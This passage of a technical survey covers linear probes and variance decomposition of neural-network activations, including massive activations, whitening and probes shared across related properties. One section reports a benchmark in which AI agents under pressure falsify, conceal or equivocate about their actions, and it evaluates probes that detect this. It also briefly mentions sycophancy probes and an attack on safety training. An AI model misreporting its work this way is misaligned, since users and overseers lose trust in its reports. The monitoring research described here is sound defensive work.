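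The problem gets worse as the correlation approaches 1. According to *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022), the Shapley approach then gives each property an equal share, while the PMVD method gives shares that depend on the data. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one variable among several perfectly correlated ones, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval is therefore appropriate. ICON still produces a definite answer, which can look more certain than it is.

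ICON can also assign variance to a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose an output depends equally on two independent properties, h = 0.6a + 0.6b + noise, and a third property c has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with both. Then c has a correlation of 0.72 with h, higher than the 0.6 for a or b. ICON therefore adds c first and assigns it 0.52 of the variance, leaving only 0.20 for a and b together. Partial R² would assign c none. The simulation doesn't include this case, because each of its irrelevant properties correlates with at most one relevant property.

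The same rule can also hide a network's use of a shortcut. If a network's output is 0.5 · melanoma + 0.4 · lens + noise, and the two correlate at 0.94 in the test images, ICON attributes only about 2% of the explained variance to the lens. So a low score on strongly correlated data is weak evidence that the network ignores an artifact. The auditor needs test images in which the artifact and the disease often occur separately.

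Rane and colleagues reply that shared variance has no unique division, so anyone dividing it has to choose a rule. They chose theirs for screening, where it reduces false alarms. They also point out that the PLS weights show which properties share variance. In the example with a, b and c, all three would have large weights, so a careful auditor would know not to trust the division between them.

### Unexplained variance

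In the skin-cancer networks, the properties and diagnoses together left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. Even at the output, they left 55% unexplained in the network without the shortcut and 42% in a network trained with it. The percentages for the lens and the timestamp were shares of the explained variance only.

An auditor can't tell from this figure whether the network uses a property that isn't on the list or encodes a listed property nonlinearly. For example, suppose harm and length are independent yes/no properties, each yes half the time, and an activation entry is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. The two properties completely determine the entry, but a linear regression on them explains none of its variance, so ICON would report all of it as unexplained.

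Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained share mixes these two sources, and they suggest trying a nonlinear form of PLS next. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by building the division into the model, which someone auditing an existing model can't do. The model's activations are a sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, and training discourages reliance on the residual.

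### Variance and use

A property can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. In the simulated images, 13 properties affected the pictures but not the outcome. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% at the output. Even a perfect method would therefore have ranked them highly in the earlier layer.

A network can also learn a property perfectly even though that property explains little of a layer's variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen,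 Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that one of these networks used both properties. Moving the activations along either property's direction changed the network's answer for that property but not for the other, except when the move along the hard direction was extremely large. Smaller moves were enough to change the answer for the hard property, which fits its smaller variance. Properties that were rarer in the training data, or that the network learned later, also tended to explain less variance. Transformers showed similar effects.

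The two properties were independent, so no rule for dividing shared variance would have removed the gap. A linear probe would have predicted both, since the network's last step was linear. The probe's score therefore matters much more for monitoring a property than the property's share of variance.

Rane and colleagues recommend tracking each property's share of the variance through several layers and taking the property more seriously if its share persists to the output. In the skin-cancer networks, the early layers encoded the lens whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, but the lens's share stayed large up to the output only in the network that had. They also recommend confirming any suspicion with targeted tests like those on the brain-age network. They leave open when the shares can be interpreted as causal.

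### Language models

Nobody appears to have published an application of ICON to a language model. According to Rane and colleagues, the method needs only activations and a few hundred labelled examples. The choice of outcome is less clear, because a medical network predicts one diagnosis per image, while a language model predicts the next token at every position, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

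Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, divided the variance of language-model activations in a simpler way. He sorted the activations of 14 models by the token that came next in the text and grouped those tokens into ten categories. Each token belongs to only one category, so the variance divides into parts that don't overlap. In 13 of the models, the category explained 4% to 12% of the variance, and the token's identity within its category explained another 4% to 13%. The remaining 79% to 91% was variation between contexts that led to the same next token. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, the category explained 28%.

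If even the next token explains so little, a label such as truth or harm may explain only a few percent of the variance across a whole text, and ICON would divide only that small part. The label could explain a larger share if the researcher used only the last token of each reply, because this would remove much of the variation between positions.

Some models pass internal vectors from one reasoning step to the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) divides the variance of these vectors into a part due to the step, a part due to the particular problem, and a remainder. In arithmetic, the remainder was the largest part for every model that reasons by recurrence.

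ICON's assumption that contributions add up has some support in small transformers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies such models trained on sequences from simple random processes, such as rolls of biased dice. It describes the activations in long sequences as approaching the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the process and a vector for the current token. This description failed for sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, where no short stretch of recent tokens summarises what came before. Ordinary text also has long-range structure, so ICON might leave much of a language model's variance unexplained even if the list of properties were complete.

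## Extreme activation values and unequal variance

The share of a layer's variance that a property explains depends on how that variance is distributed. In many language models, much of it comes from a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. These extreme values distort similarity measures and influence which directions a probe uses.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

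An outlier coordinate has unusually large values at many tokens. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (*BERT Busters*, 2021) found two among the 768 coordinates of BERT-base, an early language model. They looked for coordinates where the two parameters that scale and shift a layer's output were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Up to 95% of the tokens in ordinary text had abnormally large values at these coordinates. In the related model RoBERTa, setting the outlier coordinates' scale and shift parameters to zero raised the prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while doing the same to random coordinates raised it only to 2.00.

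*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value, at one coordinate of one token, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive ones all lie in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

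Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier coordinates. They used Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier coordinates, which requires values above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25, but none of them contained a massive activation.

Massive activations vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's accuracy on five question sets at about 69%, while setting them to zero reduced it to 37%. The model's accuracy depends on these activations, but a probe can learn very little from a value that is almost the same for every text.

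These models are several generations old, but newer ones behave similarly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and middle layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations in six models to a single coordinate. When its value is extreme enough at the input of one specific feedforward network, that network outputs massive activations. Massive activations are also hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their answer, where massive activations formed again inside that channel.

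### Measurements on newer models

The largest activation values differ greatly between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fitted probes for word identity and grammatical form on 25 models and recorded activation sizes for some of them. Values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but rose gradually to 30 or 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In the middle layers of the models with large values, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. In the other models, that took hundreds of components.

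The low figure for Llama-3-8B is surprising, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that model. The likely explanation is that Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying. Llama 3 normally places a special marker before the text, and their measurements would not have included the massive activations at that marker. Qwen2.5 doesn't add a marker, so massive activations can occur at the first word of a sentence.

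*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 models from eight families, and here too the maximum activations differ by orders of magnitude between models of similar size. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, had maximum activations 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models without this design. A researcher therefore has to measure the values in her own model, at the positions she intends to probe.

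### One large coordinate and cosine similarity

Suppose two activation vectors both have the value 100 in their first coordinate, and their other 999 coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first coordinate contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to their dot product, and the other products roughly cancel. The squared length of each vector is about 10,000 + 999, so

cosine ≈ 10,000 / 10,999 ≈ 0.91

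This looks like a strong similarity, although the vectors share only one constant. If the other 999 coordinates were identical, the cosine would be 1, and if they were exact opposites, it would still be 0.82. Subtracting the average vector removes the shared 100, so the cosine can again range from −1 to 1.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this effect in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and called the coordinates responsible "rogue dimensions". In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

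A rogue coordinate can also vary a lot between tokens, in which case subtracting the mean isn't enough. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the similarities between the remaining vectors explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. So the coordinate had also determined which pairs of tokens looked alike. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which deals with both problems. After they standardised the vectors, the similarities agreed better with human judgements of which words are alike.

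The rogue coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so they could confound any target related to length. They also mattered less to the models' predictions than their influence on cosine similarity would suggest.

### Why penalised probes prefer high-variance directions

A constant offset doesn't change a linear probe's predictions, because the constant b absorbs it. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change them either if the probe is fitted by least squares without a penalty and there are enough examples to determine the weights. Multiplying a coordinate by 100 divides its fitted weight by 100, which leaves every prediction the same.

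A penalty on the squared weights changes this. To see why, describe the activations by their positions along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in which they are uncorrelated. Let λₖ be the variance along direction k, and wₖ the probe's weight on it. The size of that direction's typical contribution to the score is then measured by vₖ = wₖ√λₖ. Substituting wₖ = vₖ/√λₖ into the penalty gives

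‖w‖² = Σₖ wₖ² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

A direction with a variance of 10,000 can therefore influence the score as much as one with a variance of 1 while adding only a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty. Holstege and colleagues use this formula to explain why probes favour high-variance directions.

A ridge regression probe that minimises the mean squared error plus τ‖w‖² keeps a share λₖ/(λₖ + τ) of the least-squares weight on direction k, where λₖ is the variance of the activations along that direction. With τ = 1, this share is 99.99% for a variance of 10,000, 50% for a variance of 1, and 1% for a variance of 0.01. The probe can therefore miss a target that the activations encode clearly but in a low-variance direction.

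An outlier coordinate that is unrelated to the target does little harm to a least-squares fit, because its weight is already close to zero. A high-variance coordinate can do more harm if it correlates with the label in the training data, as one that encodes position or punctuation might.

Leaving out the penalty doesn't always help. With more coordinates than examples, a logistic probe can normally separate the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent then keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the w with the smallest ‖w‖² that gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Minimising ‖w‖² biases this solution toward high-variance directions, just as the penalty does.

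Stopping the fit early has a similar effect. When gradient descent minimises squared error, each step removes a fraction ηλₖ of the remaining error in the weight on direction k, where η is the step size. If the largest variance is 10,000, a safe step size is 1/10,000. After 1,000 steps, the weight on a direction with variance 1 has covered only about 10% of the distance to its best value. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) calls standardising essential for its probes because large activations would otherwise dominate the optimiser's steps, and accuracy would reflect the scale of the activations more than the information in them.

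A very weak penalty and an exact solution avoid much of this. Li and Subramani solved their ridge regressions exactly, adding a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the squared error summed over all examples. Their probes still identified grammatical forms such as plural or past tense with 95.9% accuracy halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 97.4% for Llama-3-8B, which didn't have such large values at the same positions.

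### How whitening changes the preference

Whitening divides the position along each principal component by √λₖ. This makes every variance 1, so the penalty becomes Σvₖ² and no longer depends on direction. Standardising equalises only the variances of the original coordinates. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.98, the variance is still 1.98 along one diagonal and 0.02 along the other. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) shows that language-model activations have substantial covariance between coordinates.

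Holstege and colleagues' theorem explains why whitening helped so much in the simulation described earlier, even with more noise inputs than examples. If positive and negative labels are equally common, the whitened probe's weights on the label's input and the confound's input approach those that least squares would give with unlimited data and no noise inputs. The confound's scale then doesn't matter, because a confound ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. The confound still has some influence because the label's own input is slightly noisy and the confound helps correct for that.

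Whitening works here because Σvₖ² is the variance of the probe's scores. A probe that uses both inputs gives higher scores to examples where the label and confound agree than to examples where they disagree. If every example must score at least 1 in the right direction, the examples where they agree score more than 1, which adds variance without any benefit. When the label's input has no noise and there are fewer inputs than examples, the whitened probe does not use the confound.

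In the simulation, the method had poor test accuracy when the number of noise inputs was close to the number of examples. In this range, some directions have almost no variance in the sample by chance, and whitening magnifies them enormously. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the principal components but corrects each estimated variance before whitening. On real data, this made no statistically significant difference compared with plain whitening.

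They used three standard benchmarks, each with a known confound:

- **Waterbirds** asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. The background usually matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** asks whether a person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** is the sentence-pair task from Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. Negation words are more common in its contradictory pairs.

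The researchers fine-tuned an image network or BERT on each task and fitted logistic probes to the final-layer activations. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and confound where it is least accurate.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with raw activations and by 23.6 points compared with standardised ones, so standardising was about 10 points worse than using raw activations. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. The results with newer networks were similar, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

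When many linear probes separate the training data, the scale of the inputs affects which of them the fit selects. Standardising can therefore affect the result, even though *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) correctly points out that it can't change whether a linear probe can separate two classes.

Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to three existing methods for reducing reliance on confounds. Whitening improved two of them on Waterbirds compared with using raw activations. Most other differences weren't significant, and on MultiNLI whitening lowered one method's worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups also fell slightly in a few comparisons on CelebA.

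Whitening reduces reliance on a confound only if the confound has more variance than the target. If the target has more variance, whitening increases the confound's influence. On MultiNLI, the probe did shift towards lower-variance directions, but without any benefit. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require them. Their text experiments, which used BERT and DeBERTa, don't show how much whitening would help on a large generative model.

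Whitening also makes it harder to interpret how much variance a set of properties explains. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) considers activations that are an exact linear function of three properties plus slight noise. The properties explain more than 95% of the variance in the first three whitened components but less than 30% in the first 64, because whitening gives each noise direction as much variance as a direction that encodes the properties. ICON's shares would be harder to interpret for the same reason.

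Keeping only the leading components limits this amplification of noise. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), whitened activations from Llama-2-7B worked best with 768 of their 4,096 dimensions. The task was choosing training data, so the best number for a probe may be quite different.

### What each remedy removes

Massive activations need to be handled before standardising or whitening, because they distort the statistics that both methods use. For example, suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at ordinary tokens but equals 2,500 at the first token of every 200-token reply. Its standard deviation over all tokens is 176, so standardising divides the ordinary values by 176, and a penalised probe can then hardly use them.

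The safeguards in whitening can fail for the same reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that adds 0.01% of the largest variance to every variance, so that whitening doesn't scale up directions with tiny variance too much. In the example, the largest variance is about 31,000, so this adds 3.1 to each variance. A direction with a variance of 0.01 would have a variance of 0.003 after whitening instead of 1.

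Dropping the first token solves the problem in this example. It also loses no information when the target concerns the whole reply, because in a left-to-right model the first token's activations don't depend on any later text. In LLaMA2-7B, though, massive activations would remain at the first full stop or line break. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a filter that doesn't depend on position. It subtracts the mean, then removes every training vector whose length is more than ten times the median.

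Clipping keeps the token but limits the value. With a limit of 10 standard deviations, calculated from ordinary tokens, the 2,500 in the example becomes 10. The mean has to be subtracted before clipping, because otherwise a coordinate with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 1 would be clipped to 10 at every token.

| Remedy | Removes | Risk or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the first token | Massive activations at that token | Misses those at later tokens |
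| Filtering by vector length | Tokens with massive activations, wherever they are | Can discard unusual tokens that matter |
| Standardising | Differences in mean and variance between coordinates | Leaves correlations, and can increase reliance on a confound |
| Clipping | The size of extreme values | Makes all values beyond the limit equal |
| Whitening | Correlations and all differences in variance | Amplifies noise in low-variance directions |
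| Robust loss | Most of the influence of extreme labels | Doesn't protect against extreme activations |

All of these remedies should be applied to the probe's data. Setting massive activations to zero in the running model would damage the behaviour that the probe is supposed to monitor.

### Extreme labels and extreme examples

A robust loss addresses the separate problem of extreme target values. In the earlier example, a length probe was typically off by 50 tokens but missed one very long reply by 9,800. Under squared error, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to its error, so for similar activations that reply has 196 times the influence of a typical one. A Huber loss with a threshold of 100 tokens caps the influence at that point, so the long reply has only twice the influence of a typical one. Predicting the logarithm of the length also reduces the problem, but it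 changes the goal to keeping relative errors small.

Extreme activations can defeat a robust loss. Suppose a probe has a single input. In 999 examples, the input has a standard deviation of 1 and the label equals the input, so the right weight is 1. In one further example, the input is 1,000 and the label is 0. Least squares then gives a weight of

999 / (999 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001

The probe now predicts almost nothing for the ordinary examples. Its error on the extreme example is only about 1, no larger than a typical error on the others, so the Huber loss does not treat that example differently. Clipping the input or removing the example would work.

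Sometimes the extreme cases are what the researcher wants to find. If a length probe is meant to warn of runaway replies, a robust loss may fit ordinary replies better but runaway ones worse. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence remains, and builds probes from their outputs. The probes were run on 10,000 text samples, and the score at the first position of each chunk was discarded because the start marker tends to produce anomalously high values there. High scores elsewhere occurred near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, where the model was also tracking how much was left. A cut-off based only on the size of the score could have removed these cases too.

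## What probes for related properties share in language models

Fitting probes together helps when labels are scarce and the targets depend on the same activation directions. Most studies that predict several properties of a language model fit each probe separately, so they don't directly test whether fitting them together helps. Comparing the separate probes still gives some idea of how much they share.

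### Separate probes for several properties

Dong and colleagues predicted the length of a model's reply and five other properties before the model produced its first token. They predicted how many steps a maths solution would take, which of four animals a story would feature, and which of five options the model would choose after reasoning about a question. They also predicted whether the model would answer a hard question correctly, which they call confidence, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

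The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. Each property had its own prompts and small non-linear probe. The probes for choices and correctness did better than guessing on both held-out prompts and a second dataset. Predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models.

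No two properties used the same prompts, so these results can't show whether the probes rely on common directions. The best layer also varied between properties, which makes it harder to share a probe. Length and number of steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option from later ones. Correctness was about equally predictable from all but the first few layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports something similar for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the best layer and the best way of combining tokens depended on the behaviour and the data. A shared probe on a single layer would probably be less accurate than separate probes for at least one property.

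In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the vectors that attention adds at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe used ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten harmless ones. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data. It fell to 0.65 on 100 harmful prompts and 100 maths problems from other datasets, where each prompt's harm score was the highest of its 55 probe scores.

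The 55 weight vectors were very similar. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. All 55 probes apparently used the same ten harmless prompts, so this direction may describe what is unusual about those prompts, which would make it less useful as a shared probe.

This effect can be strong. Suppose the average activations for the 55 kinds of harm each lie at distance 1 from some centre, in directions at right angles to each other, and the average harmless activation lies at distance 4.5 in a direction at right angles to all of those. Subtracting the harmless average from each harmful one gives 55 vectors. A single direction accounts for 95% of their total squared length, even though the kinds of harm share no direction of their own.

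The highest-scoring words also raise doubts, because the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The activations also encode information about harm outside the common direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy was still high. Pushing activations away from the common direction did affect the model, cutting the success rate of one automated attack on its safety training from 94% to 50%.

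### Three kinds of deception in agents

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and pressured the agents with, for example, an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. It labelled false claims as falsification, omission of a known problem as concealment, and evasive wording about a known problem as equivocation.

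To predict these labels, the researchers ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained three separate logistic probes on its layer 27. Since real examples of concealment and equivocation were rare, they added synthetic dialogues to the training data. A transcript's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. The table shows results on real transcripts from Gemini models, with thresholds set by the share of neutral turns that raise a false alarm:

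| Target | Deceptive / other transcripts | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 19% | 57% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 18% | 36% | 74% |

Only two of the 39 deceptive transcripts weren't falsification, so the test provides almost no evidence about the probes for concealment and equivocation. It does show that combining several probes can reduce detection. At the 5% setting, the falsification probe caught all 37 falsification cases, while an alarm that went off when any probe crossed its threshold caught 29 of the 39 deceptive transcripts. The combined alarm therefore missed at least eight falsification cases that the single probe caught. Presumably the extra probes added false alarms, and the thresholds had to be raised to compensate.

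The false-alarm rates are for single turns, so they understate the rate for whole transcripts, which averaged 16 turns in the benchmark. If false alarms were independent across turns, an honest 16-turn transcript would have a 56% chance of at least one at the 5% setting. GLM-4.7-Flash was also processing text that another model had written, so its activations can't reveal a deception that leaves no trace in the transcript.

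### Predicting one attribute with another's probe

Applying a probe for one property to another is a more direct way to look for common directions. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They used the years of birth, death and start of work for 402 people, and the area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude of 777 places. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion.

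The researchers asked each model questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and saved the activation at the last token. For each attribute, they fitted a separate partial least squares probe on 1,000 other examples. They then tested probes on other attributes, for example by applying the area probe to activations from population questions and computing the rank correlation between its predictions and the true populations. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so different units don't matter.

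In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute correlation averaged 0.82 for a probe's own attribute and 0.25 for the others. Some carry-over is expected, since people born later also start work later. But for some pairs, including some among area, population and latitude, the carry-over was stronger than the correlation between the true values. The probe for start of work predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

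Probes may carry over between attributes because the last token of a question already encodes how large the answer will be, whatever the question is about. Training probes for different attributes would then give the same direction. Takagi and colleagues also ran the experiment with only the name, such as "Texas", in the prompt. The average correlation was 0.74 for the probe's own attribute and still 0.21 for the others, so the question can't account for most of the carry-over.

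To find out which attribute a probe mainly detects, they used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed:

r(a, b | c) = (r_ab − r_ac · r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²))

Suppose the predictions of a start-of-work probe correlate at 0.90 with the start of work and at 0.93 with the birth year, and the two years correlate at 0.95. The predictions' partial correlation with the birth year is then 0.55, but with the start of work it is only 0.14. A small difference between the ordinary correlations becomes a large one. The actual results for Llama 3.1 8B were of this kind:

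| Probe for | Compared with | Own attribute, other held fixed | Other attribute, own held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | peaks above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known facts more firmly and mix less-known attributes up with them. A model may store a scientist's birth year accurately but the year her career began only roughly. A shared direction for both years would then predict both well for most people, but would be wrong for someone who started work at 50. A probe can therefore have high average accuracy on correlated targets without any information about what distinguishes them.

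### Comparing probes by their scores

Testing every probe on every target shows how far predictions carry over, but not why. The obvious explanation is that some weight vectors point in similar directions. Plain cosine similarity is a poor measure of this, so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses the covariance-weighted cosine mentioned earlier, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

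Here u and v are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the result is the correlation between the scores. (The better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ because it compares data points, not weights.)

The plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can differ greatly. For example, suppose an activation vector has 8,192 entries, of which 100 have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.0001. Two probes both put a weight of 1 on each of the 100 entries, and unrelated random weights of about the same size on the others. Their plain cosine is about 100/8,192, or 0.01. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.99, because the random weights hardly affect either probe's score. Real activations are somewhat like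 this. In the truthfulness data, the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions.

When two probes predict different properties, the measure can be high simply because the labels coincide in the test data. In the earlier example with truth and reply length, it was 0.8 even though each probe used a different entry. To look for a common direction, it is better to compute the measure on data in which the two properties occur independently.

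### Which kinds of truthfulness share a direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applies the measure to one property in many settings. The data include five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. They also include three existing honesty tests and two new kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie.

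Logistic probes trained separately on each setting had an AUROC above 0.95 on that setting. Probes for any of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four and on some of the honesty tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. Its training labels counted true statements as lies, so the low score suggests that it partly detects literal truth.

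Training a base model to chat seems to widen the gap. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the first four kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

Yet a single probe trained on all the settings together did about as well on each one as the best separate probe. A common direction can exist even when no separate probe finds it. In a toy example with two settings, A and B, the label is +1 or −1, and an entry g equals the label plus noise of variance 1 in both settings. In setting A, another entry, a, equals the label plus noise of variance 0.1. In setting B, a is pure noise of variance 1.

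In the best probe for A, the weight on a is ten times the weight on g, because a is much cleaner. In B, the weight on a mostly adds noise, and the probe's AUROC is 0.56. A probe that uses g alone would score 0.92 in both settings, but we would need data from both to have a reason to prefer it.

In further experiments, the researchers removed directions from the activations one after another. The first direction that worked in every setting had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. After removing several such directions, and then those that only some settings shared, they still found directions that predicted truth in one setting and were nearly useless in the others. Truthfulness therefore has general, partly shared and setting-specific directions. The setting-specific directions mattered more to the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Adding most of them to its activations made correct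 answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while adding the general direction had the opposite effect.

### Why similar scores predict transfer

The correlation between two probes' scores predicted transfer almost perfectly in these experiments (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for plain cosine). *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested whether this holds more widely, using three models, several layers and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, while for plain cosine it dropped as low as 0.06.

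They also proved why the relationship is nearly a straight line. The proof compares two probes on the new data. The candidate was trained elsewhere, and the reference was trained on the new data themselves. Let s be the difference between the candidate's average scores for positive and negative examples, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If scores within each class follow a normal distribution, then

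AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now scale the candidate so that its within-class variance is 1. When positives and negatives are equally common, the gap s between the class averages adds s²/4 to the variance, giving 1 + s²/4 in total.

The reference probe is assumed to be Fisher's discriminant, the linear probe with the largest possible separation, which we can call z. Its scores have a total variance of z²(1 + z²/4), and their covariance with the candidate's scores is s(1 + z²/4). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

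cos_Σ = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

For large z this approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both this expression and the AUROC rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other nearly cancels the curvature:

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine (large z) | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + cosine/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
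| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. In simulations, the linear relationship held even when scores were clearly not normal. R² fell to 0.84 with strongly unbalanced classes and to 0.67 with poorly separated classes, because datasets then follow lines with different slopes. On real activations, R² fell to 0.79 with a difference-of-means reference probe and to 0.83 with the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance.

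Ying and colleagues report a z above 20 for every real dataset. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a separation of only 3.3, so these high values are probably due in part to overfitting, given how many coordinates the activations have.

For now, the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new data, and anyone who has those can compute the candidate's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trying reference probes that need no labels.

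### Moving a set of probes to another model

So far, all the comparisons have been within one model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask what two models must have in common for a whole set of probes to carry over from one to the other. They call this the "probe-visible quotient".

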